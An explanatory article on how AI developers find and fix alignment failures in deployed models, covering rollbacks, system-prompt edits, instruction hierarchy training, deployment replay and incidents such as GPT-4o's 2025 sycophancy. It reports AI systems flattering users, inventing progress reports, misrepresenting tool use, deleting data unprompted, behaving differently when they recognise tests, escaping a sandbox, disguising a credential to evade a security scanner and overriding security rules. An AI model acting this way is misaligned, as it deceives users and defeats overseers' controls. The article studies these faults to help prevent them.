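# How AI labs fix alignment failures in models already in use

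## What a deployed model is made of and how it changes after release

Large language models are the AI systems behind assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. They sometimes behave in ways their developer doesn't intend and users wouldn't reasonably expect, such as praising a bad plan, misreporting their own work, or deleting files without permission. These behaviours are called alignment failures. Developers test for them before release but discover some only once the public is using the model, and a released model may stay in service for a year or more.

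A developer who finds such a fault can build a new model by repeating the whole training sequence (full retraining), which is slow and expensive. Cheaper remedies are to return to an earlier version, rewrite the instructions that precede each conversation, train the existing model a little further, or put filters around it. These remedies act on different parts of the system.

### The parts of a deployed system

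The core of a deployed model is its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how likely the model is to produce each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) after any given text. Training sets the weights, and ordinary use does not change them. To change how the model itself behaves, a developer has to produce a new set of weights.

The system prompt is a block of instructions in ordinary language, written by the provider or the application's developer, that the model receives before the user's first message. In Claude's apps, it supplies current information, such as details of Anthropic's products, and encourages habits such as discussing topics factually, according to Anthropic's *System prompts*. A system prompt can also make up for knowledge that the weights lack. When Anthropic moved its apps from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it dropped a clarification about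 the Trump presidency because the new model's knowledge, which ran to January 2026, already covered the point, according to daily.dev's *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*.

Classifiers are separate models that check what goes into the main model or comes out of it, and can block, flag or reroute it. A lab can use them to turn one set of weights into two products. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights, to vetted partners who defend critical software. Fable 5 adds safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. It scores about as well as Mythos 5 except where its classifiers trigger, and there its scores fall to around those of the older Opus 4.8. The safeguards on Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, also send some tasks to older models. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* reports that when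 the safeguards intervened during the company's own benchmark runs, Opus 4.8 completed the cybersecurity tasks and Opus 5 completed the biology tasks.

The rest of a deployed model is surrounding software. A router sends each request to a model, sampling logic picks words from the model's probabilities, and settings control how much computation goes into an answer. For example, GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 with a setting that runs computation in parallel, according to OpenAI's documentation for that release (2026).

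A provider can change text and settings in minutes. Swapping one existing set of weights for another takes about a day at large scale. In April 2025, OpenAI edited GPT-4o's system prompt late on a Sunday night to curb an update's flattery, then needed around 24 hours to restore the previous version, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Adjusting the threshold at which a classifier triggers is quick, but training a new classifier can take days or weeks. A short round of extra training for the main model may take days, plus time for testing, and a complete new model usually takes months.

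### How training produces the weights

The first stage, pre-training, uses enormous quantities of text. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The penalty for each prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the training program adjusts all the weights slightly to lower that penalty. After trillions of repetitions, the result is a base model, which has learned grammar, facts and many skills but does not yet behave consistently as an assistant. Given a question, it may answer, or it may continue with more questions, as a web page might.

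Supervised fine-tuning teaches the base model to answer prompts. The developer collects example prompts with ideal responses, which OpenAI takes from human writers and existing models, and trains the model on them in much the same way as before. This makes the model more likely to produce responses like the examples. The method works well for tone, format, and anything else a person can demonstrate.

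Reinforcement learning then works from scores instead of demonstrations. The model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to make higher-rated responses more likely. OpenAI's signals include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. In the simplest case, the total reward is a weighted sum, R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …, where each r is one signal and each w its importance. Raising one w or adding a new term makes the other signals count for relatively less, so a change meant to improve one trait can weaken control over another.

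Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together make up post-training, which used to cost far less than pre-training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* gives outside estimates of roughly $200 million for pre-training GPT-4.5, a model from early 2025, and $2 million for post-training it. Labs probably spend a larger share on post-training now, because the methods behind "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, made extra spending on it far more productive. Even so, a lab can repeat post-training on a base model it already owns without paying for pre-training again.

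### Snapshots, aliases and two routes to a model

Because a lab may produce many sets of weights from one base model, customers need to know which set they are getting. A snapshot is a model version whose weights the provider promises not to change. An alias is a name that the provider can point at a newer snapshot. For example, `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929` is a snapshot, and `claude-sonnet-4-5` was an alias for the most recent snapshot of that model. Anthropic dropped the dates from snapshot names starting with the 4.6 generation, so `claude-sonnet-4-6` looks like an alias. But in *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic defines it as a fixed snapshot and promises to release any updated version under a new name.

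OpenAI maintains aliases that it often points to new models. On March 16, 2026, it made a small correction to GPT-5.3 Instant in ChatGPT to reduce teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…", according to its *Model Release Notes*. The same day, according to its *Changelog*, it pointed the alias `gpt-5.3-chat-latest` to the model then in ChatGPT, so business customers who called the alias received the correction without doing anything. An alias can also point to different models on different platforms. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, `opus` points to Opus 5.5 on Google Cloud's Agent Platform and to Opus 4.6 on Microsoft Foundry, as Anthropic documents.

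When a provider offers a fixed snapshot of a model, it guarantees that the weights won't change, but it can still change the software around them. Anthropic says it may update components such as the router, safety classifiers and sampling logic without changing the model's name, and warns that these updates occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. A provider can therefore deliver a fix to customers on an old snapshot, as long as the fix doesn't change the weights.

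People use these models through the provider's own chat products or through an application programming interface (API). In chat products such as ChatGPT or the Claude apps, the provider writes the system prompt and chooses which models to offer, and it can replace either for everybody. With the API, a customer's software sends requests to a model by name. API customers write their own system prompts and can keep calling one snapshot, which is called pinning. Anthropic's updates to the system prompt in its apps do not apply to the API.

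A lab can remove a model from its own product and still offer it through the API. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, but made no change to the API at the time. In November 2026, two GPT-4o snapshots from 2024 were still accepting API requests, and OpenAI's published schedule listed their shutdown date as January 14, 2027. A fault in those snapshots could have remained in other companies' products for eleven months after it disappeared from ChatGPT.

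### Lifecycle stages

Providers label models by how close they are to withdrawal. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* defines four stages:

| Stage | Meaning at Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Active | Full support; recommended for use |
| Legacy | No further updates; deprecation may follow |
| Deprecated | Still works, but has a retirement date and a recommended successor |
| Retired | Requests fail |

A "legacy" model no longer receives updates but still answers requests. "Legacy" is the easiest of these words to misread, because in ordinary business English it suggests something old that a company still maintains. OpenAI used the word in the same sense in the August 2026 version of its *Deprecations*, where it also hinted that developers should switch to another model. By November OpenAI had reduced its labels to active, deprecated and shutdown, with no separate label for a model that works but no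 longer receives updates.

Anthropic does not spell out what a model loses when it becomes a legacy model. If the weights behind a name never change, an active snapshot receives no new weights either. A legacy model presumably loses the prospect of a corrected snapshot in the same line, and perhaps some attention to the software around it. The label may matter little in practice, since no model in Anthropic's December 2026 status table carries it. Models there go straight from active to deprecated, and the company gives customers some weeks of notice before retirement.

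### How often labs release new versions

Labs train new versions of their models often, so infrequent training does not explain why they need quick remedies. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and over the following year shipped five major updates to its personality and helpfulness, each with new post-training. Anthropic's *Release notes* lists five Opus releases in 2026, six to ten weeks apart: Opus 4.6 on February 5, Opus 4.7 on April 16, Opus 4.8 on May 28, Opus 5 on July 24 and Opus 5.5 on September 22. OpenAI kept a similar pace, with GPT-5.4 in March, GPT-5.5 in April, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, according to *OpenAI API models* on endoflife.date, a third-party tracker.

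Labs often keep older models available after releasing new ones, so correcting a fault in the newest model doesn't by itself help people who still use an older one. All five of those Opus models were still active in December 2026, and a sixth, Opus 4.5, was deprecated but still worked. According to Anthropic's *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations*, the company has historically deprecated most models about a year after release. Some of OpenAI's models have lasted much longer. GPT-4 was released in March 2023 and stayed in the API until October 23, 2026.

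Labs mostly keep secret how much of each release is newly trained. In *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, the forecasting group AI Futures Project complains that OpenAI does not disclose which base model a product uses or how many rounds of post-training it had. The group guesses from prices and knowledge cutoffs (the dates at which training data thins out). Models with similar prices are probably similar in size, and models with different cutoffs very probably come from different base models.

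The cutoff rule implies that Anthropic pre-trained a new base model in the spring of 2026, since Anthropic gives January 2026 as the cutoff for Opus 4.7 and *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports May 2026 for Opus 5. But a lab can also move the cutoff by continuing to train an old base model on recent text. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) does little to settle the matter, as it lists only "Not applicable" under "Model dependencies" for Opus 5. The claim that full retraining is rare may well be true, but outsiders cannot check it. They can check that Anthropic, at least, promises never to change the weights behind an existing API name and releases its improvements under new names.

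### Telling an alignment failure from other faults

Users complain about many things that are not alignment failures, such as software bugs and losses of capability, and these have different remedies. When Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 before release, it found an increase in "overly agentic behavior" when the model operated a computer, meaning roughly that the model took more initiative than it should have. This was a mild alignment failure, and Anthropic judged that it did not prevent release. A software bug is a fault in the software that runs the model. On March 13, 2026, for example, OpenAI fixed a small bug in the component that converts images into input for GPT-5.4, and customers did not need to do anything to get the fix. A loss of capability means that the model has become worse at a task. For example, an upgrade to ChatGPT's voice mode in June 2025 made speech more natural but occasionally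 lowered the audio quality.

Deliberate misuse is harder to separate from alignment failure. If someone tricks a model into helping them break into a company's network, the model does something its developer didn't intend, but the user gets what they wanted. An alignment failure, as defined here, also disappoints the user's reasonable expectations. The distinction has mattered in practice. Until the spring of 2025, the safety tests that could block a launch at OpenAI dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, while the company used its tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress.

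People often cannot tell from symptoms alone which kind of fault a model has. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on problems at some settings, and accidentally shortened it at the "Extended" setting too. A user who had chosen that setting for hard questions might have noticed poorer answers and concluded that the model had lost ability, although the cause was the shorter thinking time and not the weights. OpenAI restored the old value on February 4.

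## Finding a fault after release and rolling back to an earlier version

A lab can only fix a fault it knows about, and many faults get through testing. Some are too rare for any practical test to catch. Others appear often, but nobody wrote a test for them.

### Why faults pass pre-release tests

Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction p of conversations, and each test conversation is an independent draw from the same population as the real ones. The chance that n test conversations all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean test leaves plausible, at 95% confidence:

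(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

A thousand test conversations without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 3 in 1,000. To rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 conversations without a failure. A fault that occurs once in a million conversations has about a 3% chance of appearing in those 30,000, but it occurs about 100 times a day in a service that handles 100 million conversations a day.

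Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated the probability that each query would produce a bad answer, rather than recording only whether it did. If a model refuses a query 999 times in 1,000, a single trial will almost always make the query look safe, but estimating the probability can reveal the 0.001 risk. They converted each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and found that the highest scores rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. A tester can fit that line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it to the number of queries expected after release.

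Researchers used 100 to 1,000 requests for dangerous chemical and biological instructions to forecast how likely a model was to answer the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 such requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, which is accurate enough for a warning. But testers have to know which behaviour to look for, and their queries have to resemble the ones users will send.

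Models can also often distinguish tests from real use, and a model that behaves well because it recognises a test may behave worse with customers. In the OpenAI study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 sorted transcripts into tests and real conversations. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of conventional tests, but only 5.4% of the real conversations. The format often revealed the tests, for example when a prompt asked for a file called `solution.py`. In alignment tests, GPT-5.2 reasoned about the oversight process in 62% to 76% of samples, compared with 0.12% in real use.

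### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a *New York Times* investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other company leaders began getting puzzling emails in March 2025. The writers said that ChatGPT understood them as no person had and was explaining mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. Meanwhile, the company was preparing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model.

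Engineers built many candidate versions and kept the few that scored best on intelligence and safety. They then ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users a new version and comparing the results with those from the existing one. Users preferred the answers of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

HH combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including ones to memory, user feedback and the freshness of its data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This diluted the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement). It probably also encouraged sycophancy directly, since users sometimes reward answers that agree with them. OpenAI suspected that the changes together made the model sycophantic, but called this an early assessment.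 Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler diagnosis from inside the company, that the training gave too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

OpenAI's review before launch included no specific test for sycophancy, even though its Model Spec, the published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022. The tests OpenAI did run had good results, but the A/B test was misleading because it measured users' approval, which flattery increases.

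Only an informal check picked up the problem. Experienced staff chatted with the model before launch, and some said it felt slightly off. Accounts differ on how clear this warning was. According to OpenAI, the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the *Times* that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. On either account, OpenAI launched the model because its numbers were good, despite the testers' unease.

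OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. Users complained right away. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. This took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable, so some users had the faulty version for around five days. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

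OpenAI promised to treat problems with deception, hallucination or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B results look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

The company kept at least some of these promises. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, it scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the sycophancy score on a fixed set of prompts fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early live tests, sycophantic answers became 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The live result is more convincing because a model can learn to do well on a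 fixed kind of test without improving as much elsewhere.

The 2025 promise to block launches got a harder test in September 2026, when OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for the following month. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) reports that the model had got worse in two ways: it was not always honest about which actions it had taken, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. Before the promise, such findings might not have stopped a launch.

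### When a rollback works

A rollback replaces a faulty version of a model with an earlier one. Its advantage is that the lab has already seen how the earlier version behaves with real users. It fixes the fault only if the earlier version doesn't have it too. The lab also needs to have kept the old weights and to have enough computing capacity to run them. The surrounding software must still work with the old version. If the lab has changed the format in which the model calls tools, for example, the old version may fail at tasks it used to handle.

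GPT-4o met that last condition only in part. OpenAI restored a version from late March, called GG. Altman acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, these included GG. OpenAI could have gone back further, but GG had improved at mathematics, science and coding, and the company did not want to lose those gains. A rollback restores the whole of the old version, so the further back a lab goes, the more useful improvements it loses.

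Some of the harm from sycophancy therefore probably continued after the rollback. The *Times* found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died. The *Times* did not break the count down by version, and some cases began before HH was released. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Some users disliked it for being colder.

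Restoring old weights also can't fix a fault that lies outside the weights. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code complained for six weeks about declining quality. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes the decline to three changes in the product around the model and says the model's weights were unaffected. Anthropic had to find and correct those changes, and an older model in the same product could have shown the same symptoms.

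A developer that has published a model's weights can roll the model back only in its own service. It can take down the download page and release a corrected version, but it cannot remove the copies already on other people's computers, and those people decide whether to switch.

### Finding faults in live traffic

User complaints exposed HH within a weekend because the flattery was obvious and many people found it annoying. Complaints work less well when the symptoms vary. In August and early September 2025, three infrastructure bugs made Claude's answers worse. These were not alignment failures, but they show how slow detection can be. Symptoms differed between platforms and models, and Anthropic's internal checks missed the bugs until many users had reported problems, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. Privacy rules also slowed the search, because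 they limit how and when Anthropic's engineers can read conversations, especially ones that users have not submitted as feedback. The company said this kept engineers from examining the exchanges they needed to reproduce the bugs, as quoted in Willison's *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues*.

A lab that relies on complaints will also miss faults that users enjoy. The emails Altman received in March 2025 came from people delighted with ChatGPT. To find such cases, a lab has to search its traffic and decide what to search for. At that time, OpenAI's investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not for psychological distress.

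After GPT-5's release, OpenAI looked for signs of distress in a sample of conversations. It estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The estimate does not show that the model caused these signs. Anyone who had looked for them would probably have found them quickly, because by the 3/n rule a random sample of about 4,300 users would have a 95% chance of including at least one person who showed them.

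#### Automated audits

Labs can now use AI models to read far more conversations than people could. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a system at OpenAI in which AI judges look for conversations where the user's mood gets worse, then consider whether ChatGPT did anything to cause it. Such conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of the Model Spec. In one, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete some data but did not make clear whether to delete whole rows. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted whole rows, without checking or suggesting a backup, and the user lost all the data. In another, ChatGPT promised to work in the background, which it could not do, and invented progress reports while the user waited for hours.

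The judges' main attraction is that they work without a list of faults drawn up in advance. But a search that starts from unhappy users could easily miss a flattering model, because flattery tends to keep people happy. It can also miss harm to someone outside the conversation. ChatGPT helped one user with a plan to make a girl cry, and the judge found the case only because the user became anxious too. The system covers only the chats of users whose settings allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models.

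#### Replaying real conversations before release

Traffic from an old model can also help a lab test a new one. In the method that Williams and colleagues call deployment simulation, OpenAI takes a random sample of recent conversations, removes identifying information and cuts each one off after a user's message. The new model writes the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and AI graders count the known kinds. If OpenAI releases the model, it repeats the count on real traffic to check how well the simulation predicted the results.

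The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They mainly compared replaying conversations with OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. When the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half after a release, replay correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, against 54% for the difficult prompts. GPT-5.2 also had trouble telling replayed conversations from real ones. It labelled 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, almost the same share as for the real ones.

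Forecasts of exact rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5, though a few were much worse, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The largest miss for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents the action as a search. The replay forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues trace most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the live product. They estimate that with those removed, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold.

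Assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as the previous model was about as accurate overall as replay. Replay was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed substantially. Categories with large changes matter most to a lab deciding whether to launch, but the lab does not know beforehand which ones they will be.

Replay has had one success so far in discovering new faults, and it came in hindsight. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the automated audit would have found it before release. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. In a service with 100 million messages a day, a fault just below that limit would occur nearly 500 times a day.

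Privacy also limits the data available for study. The ChatGPT study left out users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, as well as temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and traffic from ChatGPT Enterprise and the API. Its forecasts may therefore not hold for business customers, whose prompts and tools are often different. Outside researchers have even less data because, as OpenAI acknowledges, labs usually cannot share private conversations with them. When Williams and colleagues replayed chats from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent private data. The public chats are still informative, and outsiders can use them to check a lab's models independently.

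#### Models that act

Replay is harder when a model edits files or sends messages, since a faulty model could do real damage during the test. Williams and colleagues had a second model simulate the tools' responses instead. When the second model had access to the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time and a database of past tool responses, an AI judge comparing a real run with a simulated one did no better than chance at telling them apart.

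Businesses that build on these models use simpler versions of the same idea. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes tests for customer service agents. The tests ran 100 simulated conversations in under ten minutes and caught regressions before they reached customers. But they used fake versions of any tool that could change something, so they could not show what the agent would have done to real accounts.

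A lab can limit the first release of its most capable agents to a few closely watched users. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a 2026 release of this kind, inside the company, of a model built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models gave up when they met the limits of their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them. This one spent an hour finding a way out, then posted its results publicly on GitHub, although it had been told to post them only on Slack. In another task, a security scanner blocked the model from using a login credential, so the model split the credential into two disguised pieces and reassembled them later.

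OpenAI paused access, which was easy because few people depended on the model, but it could not undo everything the model had done. Staff quickly closed the GitHub post, but other researchers had already seen it and later used the method. The company then wrote new tests based on the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks, and added a monitor that tracks the whole task and can stop it. When OpenAI replayed some of the incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions. OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity, including a command to kill every process that the model had permission to kill on its machine. That command did no harm only because it timed out. OpenAI then restored limited access.

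Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* (2026), welcomed the pause but objected to relying on this cycle. He argued that finding faults in use can work if it leads developers to the underlying problem, but that a lab that patches one symptom after another is "sitting on a time bomb". OpenAI's response included both kinds of fix. Better memory for instructions addresses one cause of the misbehaviour and may prevent failures that nobody has seen yet. The monitor doesn't change the model's tendencies, so it has to catch each bad action as it happens.

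## Fixing behaviour through the system prompt

Providers often try editing the system prompt first because it takes only minutes. This was the first remedy for GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025. But a hasty edit can also cause a new problem. In 2025 and 2026, badly chosen lines of text made Anthropic's Claude Code worse at programming and led xAI's chatbot Grok to praise Hitler.

### How an instruction changes output

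A language model uses its weights to compute the probability of each possible next token, given the system prompt and the conversation so far. Editing the system prompt shifts these probabilities for everything the model writes afterwards, without changing the weights as fine-tuning would. For example, adding "answer briefly" makes a short response more likely because the model learned during training how text usually continues after such a request.

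Deleting a line added to the system prompt restores exactly the old behaviour in new conversations. In existing conversations, replies written under the faulty prompt stay in the context and may still influence the model. The provider can also limit a line to one product, one model or a small share of users.

Providers use the system prompt to correct many small habits. In one published prompt, Anthropic tells Claude not to use lists in casual conversation. According to daily.dev, the company added instructions for Opus 4.7 to reply more concisely, ask fewer clarifying questions and take more care around disordered eating.

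### How models learn to rank instructions

A system prompt can correct a model only if the model gives it priority over the user's messages. Pre-training does not teach this, so labs add it in post-training. OpenAI trains its models to give system messages the highest priority, followed by developer messages, user messages and tool outputs (*Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs*, 2026). System messages come from OpenAI, and developer messages from the company that builds an application. In OpenAI's example, a developer asks for a maths tutor that doesn't give away answers, and a user pleads for the solution to x² + 2x + 1 = 0. The model should help the user factor the equation without giving the answer, x = −1.

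Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the rule formally. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the responses that the i-th role would accept, counting from the most trusted role down. Then:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that set contains anything; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

Each role narrows the range of responses allowed by the roles above it. If a role's instruction would leave no acceptable response, the model ignores that instruction.

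To teach the rule, the OpenAI researchers gave GPT-5-Mini a trusted instruction that a short Python program could check, such as a ban on revealing a PIN. A second model wrote a lower-ranked message meant to make GPT-5-Mini break the instruction, then tested and revised it. GPT-5-Mini earned a reward when its reply obeyed the trusted instruction. Some tasks used harmless requests that looked forbidden, so that GPT-5-Mini couldn't succeed by refusing everything.

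After this training, the model's average score on 16 tests of ranking rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. With a safety policy in its system prompt, its rate of unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. A model trained this way should therefore be easier to correct by prompt after release. The training made the model slightly worse in ordinary use. Its win rate against OpenAI's older o1 model fell from 71% to 66%, and a score meant to reflect users' preferences fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

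Ranking instructions matters more when models act on their own. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. During the incident, some agents took messages from other agents as permission to override security rules in their system messages. In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026), Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues cite this case as a failure of ranking and argue that existing training sets lack conflicts between two complete tasks.

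The team built 9,544 such conflicts from simple text exercises. In one, the system message asks the model to put the user's message inside tags, while the user asks it to swap upper and lower case in the system message. Training on these exercises improved two small open models on realistic tests they had not seen. The ratio of a model's score under conflict to its score without conflict rose by 34 points for one model and 19 for the other. The team did not test the models against attackers who adapt to the new training.

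### Conflicting instructions

Current models still break the ranking often enough to matter. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations with users who tried to get round a rule in the system prompt. The models kept to the rule 84.6% of the time on average, with GPT-5.4 at 98.3%, Claude Opus 4.6 at 93.1% and the open model Qwen 3 235B at 60.4%. Models stayed within permitted topics and opinions 93.8% of the time, but obeyed a ban on all use of tools only 53.2% of the time.

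The wording of the rule made a large difference. On the same set of direct challenges, average compliance was 78.3% with a plainly stated rule and 93.2% when the prompt also told the model to ignore attempts to override it. Adding a scripted refusal lowered the score to 85.0%, but the model then had to give that refusal as well as obey the rule to pass. Even when users did not challenge the rule, models failed about 3% of the checks. A prompt fix is therefore likely to make a fault rarer but not eliminate it.

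*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports that when the system prompt and the user conflicted, some of the eight models tested favoured the system prompt, some favoured the user and others showed no preference. Llama-3.1-8B usually followed the user, but the researchers could tell from its internal activity which instruction it would follow. By altering that activity, they raised its compliance with the system prompt from 13% to 53%, though they tried this on only four conflicts. A business running a small open model should check whether the model obeys system prompts before relying on one to correct its behaviour.

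### Long conversations

A system prompt also tends to lose influence as a conversation grows. One proposed cause is attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it produces the next one. The weights add up to 1, so a longer conversation leaves less for the system prompt. If a model spread its attention evenly, a 1,000-token prompt would receive half of it at 2,000 tokens and 2% at 50,000. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) found instead that, in a small Llama 2 model, the system prompt's share was almost constant within each turn and dropped between turns. The model also followed the prompt less closely as the share dropped, but the paper did not show that the drop was the cause.

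*SEQUOR* (2026) tested how well models follow instructions over 50 turns. Accuracy fell even when the model had only one instruction from the start. When users added or replaced instructions at random points, accuracy dropped by an average of 27% between the first turn and the last.

Models can depart from instructions even when they haven't forgotten them. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) gave seven models a research brief with firm limits, then pressed them over six turns with requests such as "Make it more novel". When asked separately, the models restated the limits almost perfectly. Yet an AI judge found that the proposals departed from at least one limit in 7.9% of GPT-5.4's runs and 93.4% of Llama-3.3-70B's. Most of these departures stretched a limit without clearly breaking it, and a second, stricter judge gave much higher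 rates. Human raters found a clear violation in 37% of the pressured runs they checked, compared with 8% of single replies. The limits came from a brief, not a provider's system prompt, but repeated requests from users could probably make models depart from a provider's instructions in the same way.

Repeating an instruction during a long conversation helps a model keep following it. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models played a student with ADHD for 28 turns. Repeating the full description reduced drift from the role by 35% to 38%, and a two-sentence reminder reduced it by 22% to 27%. The best method reduced drift by 87%, using a second model to compare recent behaviour with the target and write a correction for any departures from it. No method eliminated drift. Newer models may need less repetition. Anthropic's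 *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* says that earlier Claude models sometimes needed repeated instructions.

### Customers who write their own prompts

A line added to the system prompt of the Claude apps corrects a habit only in those apps. API customers write their own system prompts, so the habit remains in their products unless they notice it and add a similar line. Providers can recommend wording, but they can't make customers use it.

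OpenAI ranks its own system message above the developer's, so in principle it could place a correction in its own message. But that would change the behaviour of snapshots that customers had chosen for their stability. It might also work poorly where the two messages conflict. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, the model's score on conflicts between system and developer messages stayed at 86% after training.

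### The Claude Code postmortem

The three changes behind Claude Code's decline in quality in spring 2026 also affected Claude Cowork and the Claude Agent SDK, but not the API, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes took so long to respond that the program seemed frozen, and in the company's tests medium effort was only slightly less capable. Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the effort setting easier to find, but most people stayed on the default, so it reversed the change on April 7.

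On March 26, Anthropic started to clear Claude's old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour, to make them faster and cheaper to resume. The program should have done this once per session, but a bug made it do so on every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less memory of why it had made its earlier choices. The bug got past code reviews and several kinds of testing, and two unrelated experiments made it hard for staff to reproduce. Anthropic fixed it on April 10. The company described these idle sessions as a corner case, but Willison (2026) reported in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* having 11 of them open and probably spending more time in such sessions than in new ones.

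The third change was a prompt fix that went wrong. Opus 4.7 was wordier than Opus 4.6, and Anthropic tried to correct this through training, the interface and the system prompt. It added an instruction to the prompt to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and final responses to 100 words or fewer, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic saw no regression in several weeks of internal tests and shipped the instruction with Opus 4.7 on April 16.

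While investigating the complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests and removed lines from the prompt one at a time to measure the effect of each, a method called ablation. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company withdrew the line on April 20, after four days.

Anthropic had noted that Opus 4.7's wordiness made it smarter on hard problems, so the limit probably cut some useful reasoning along with the padding. The line was also added to the prompts for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, although it was meant to fix a problem in Opus 4.7. The damage came from the line in combination with other prompt changes. Ablation can catch this kind of interaction because it measures the effect of each line with the rest of the prompt in place.

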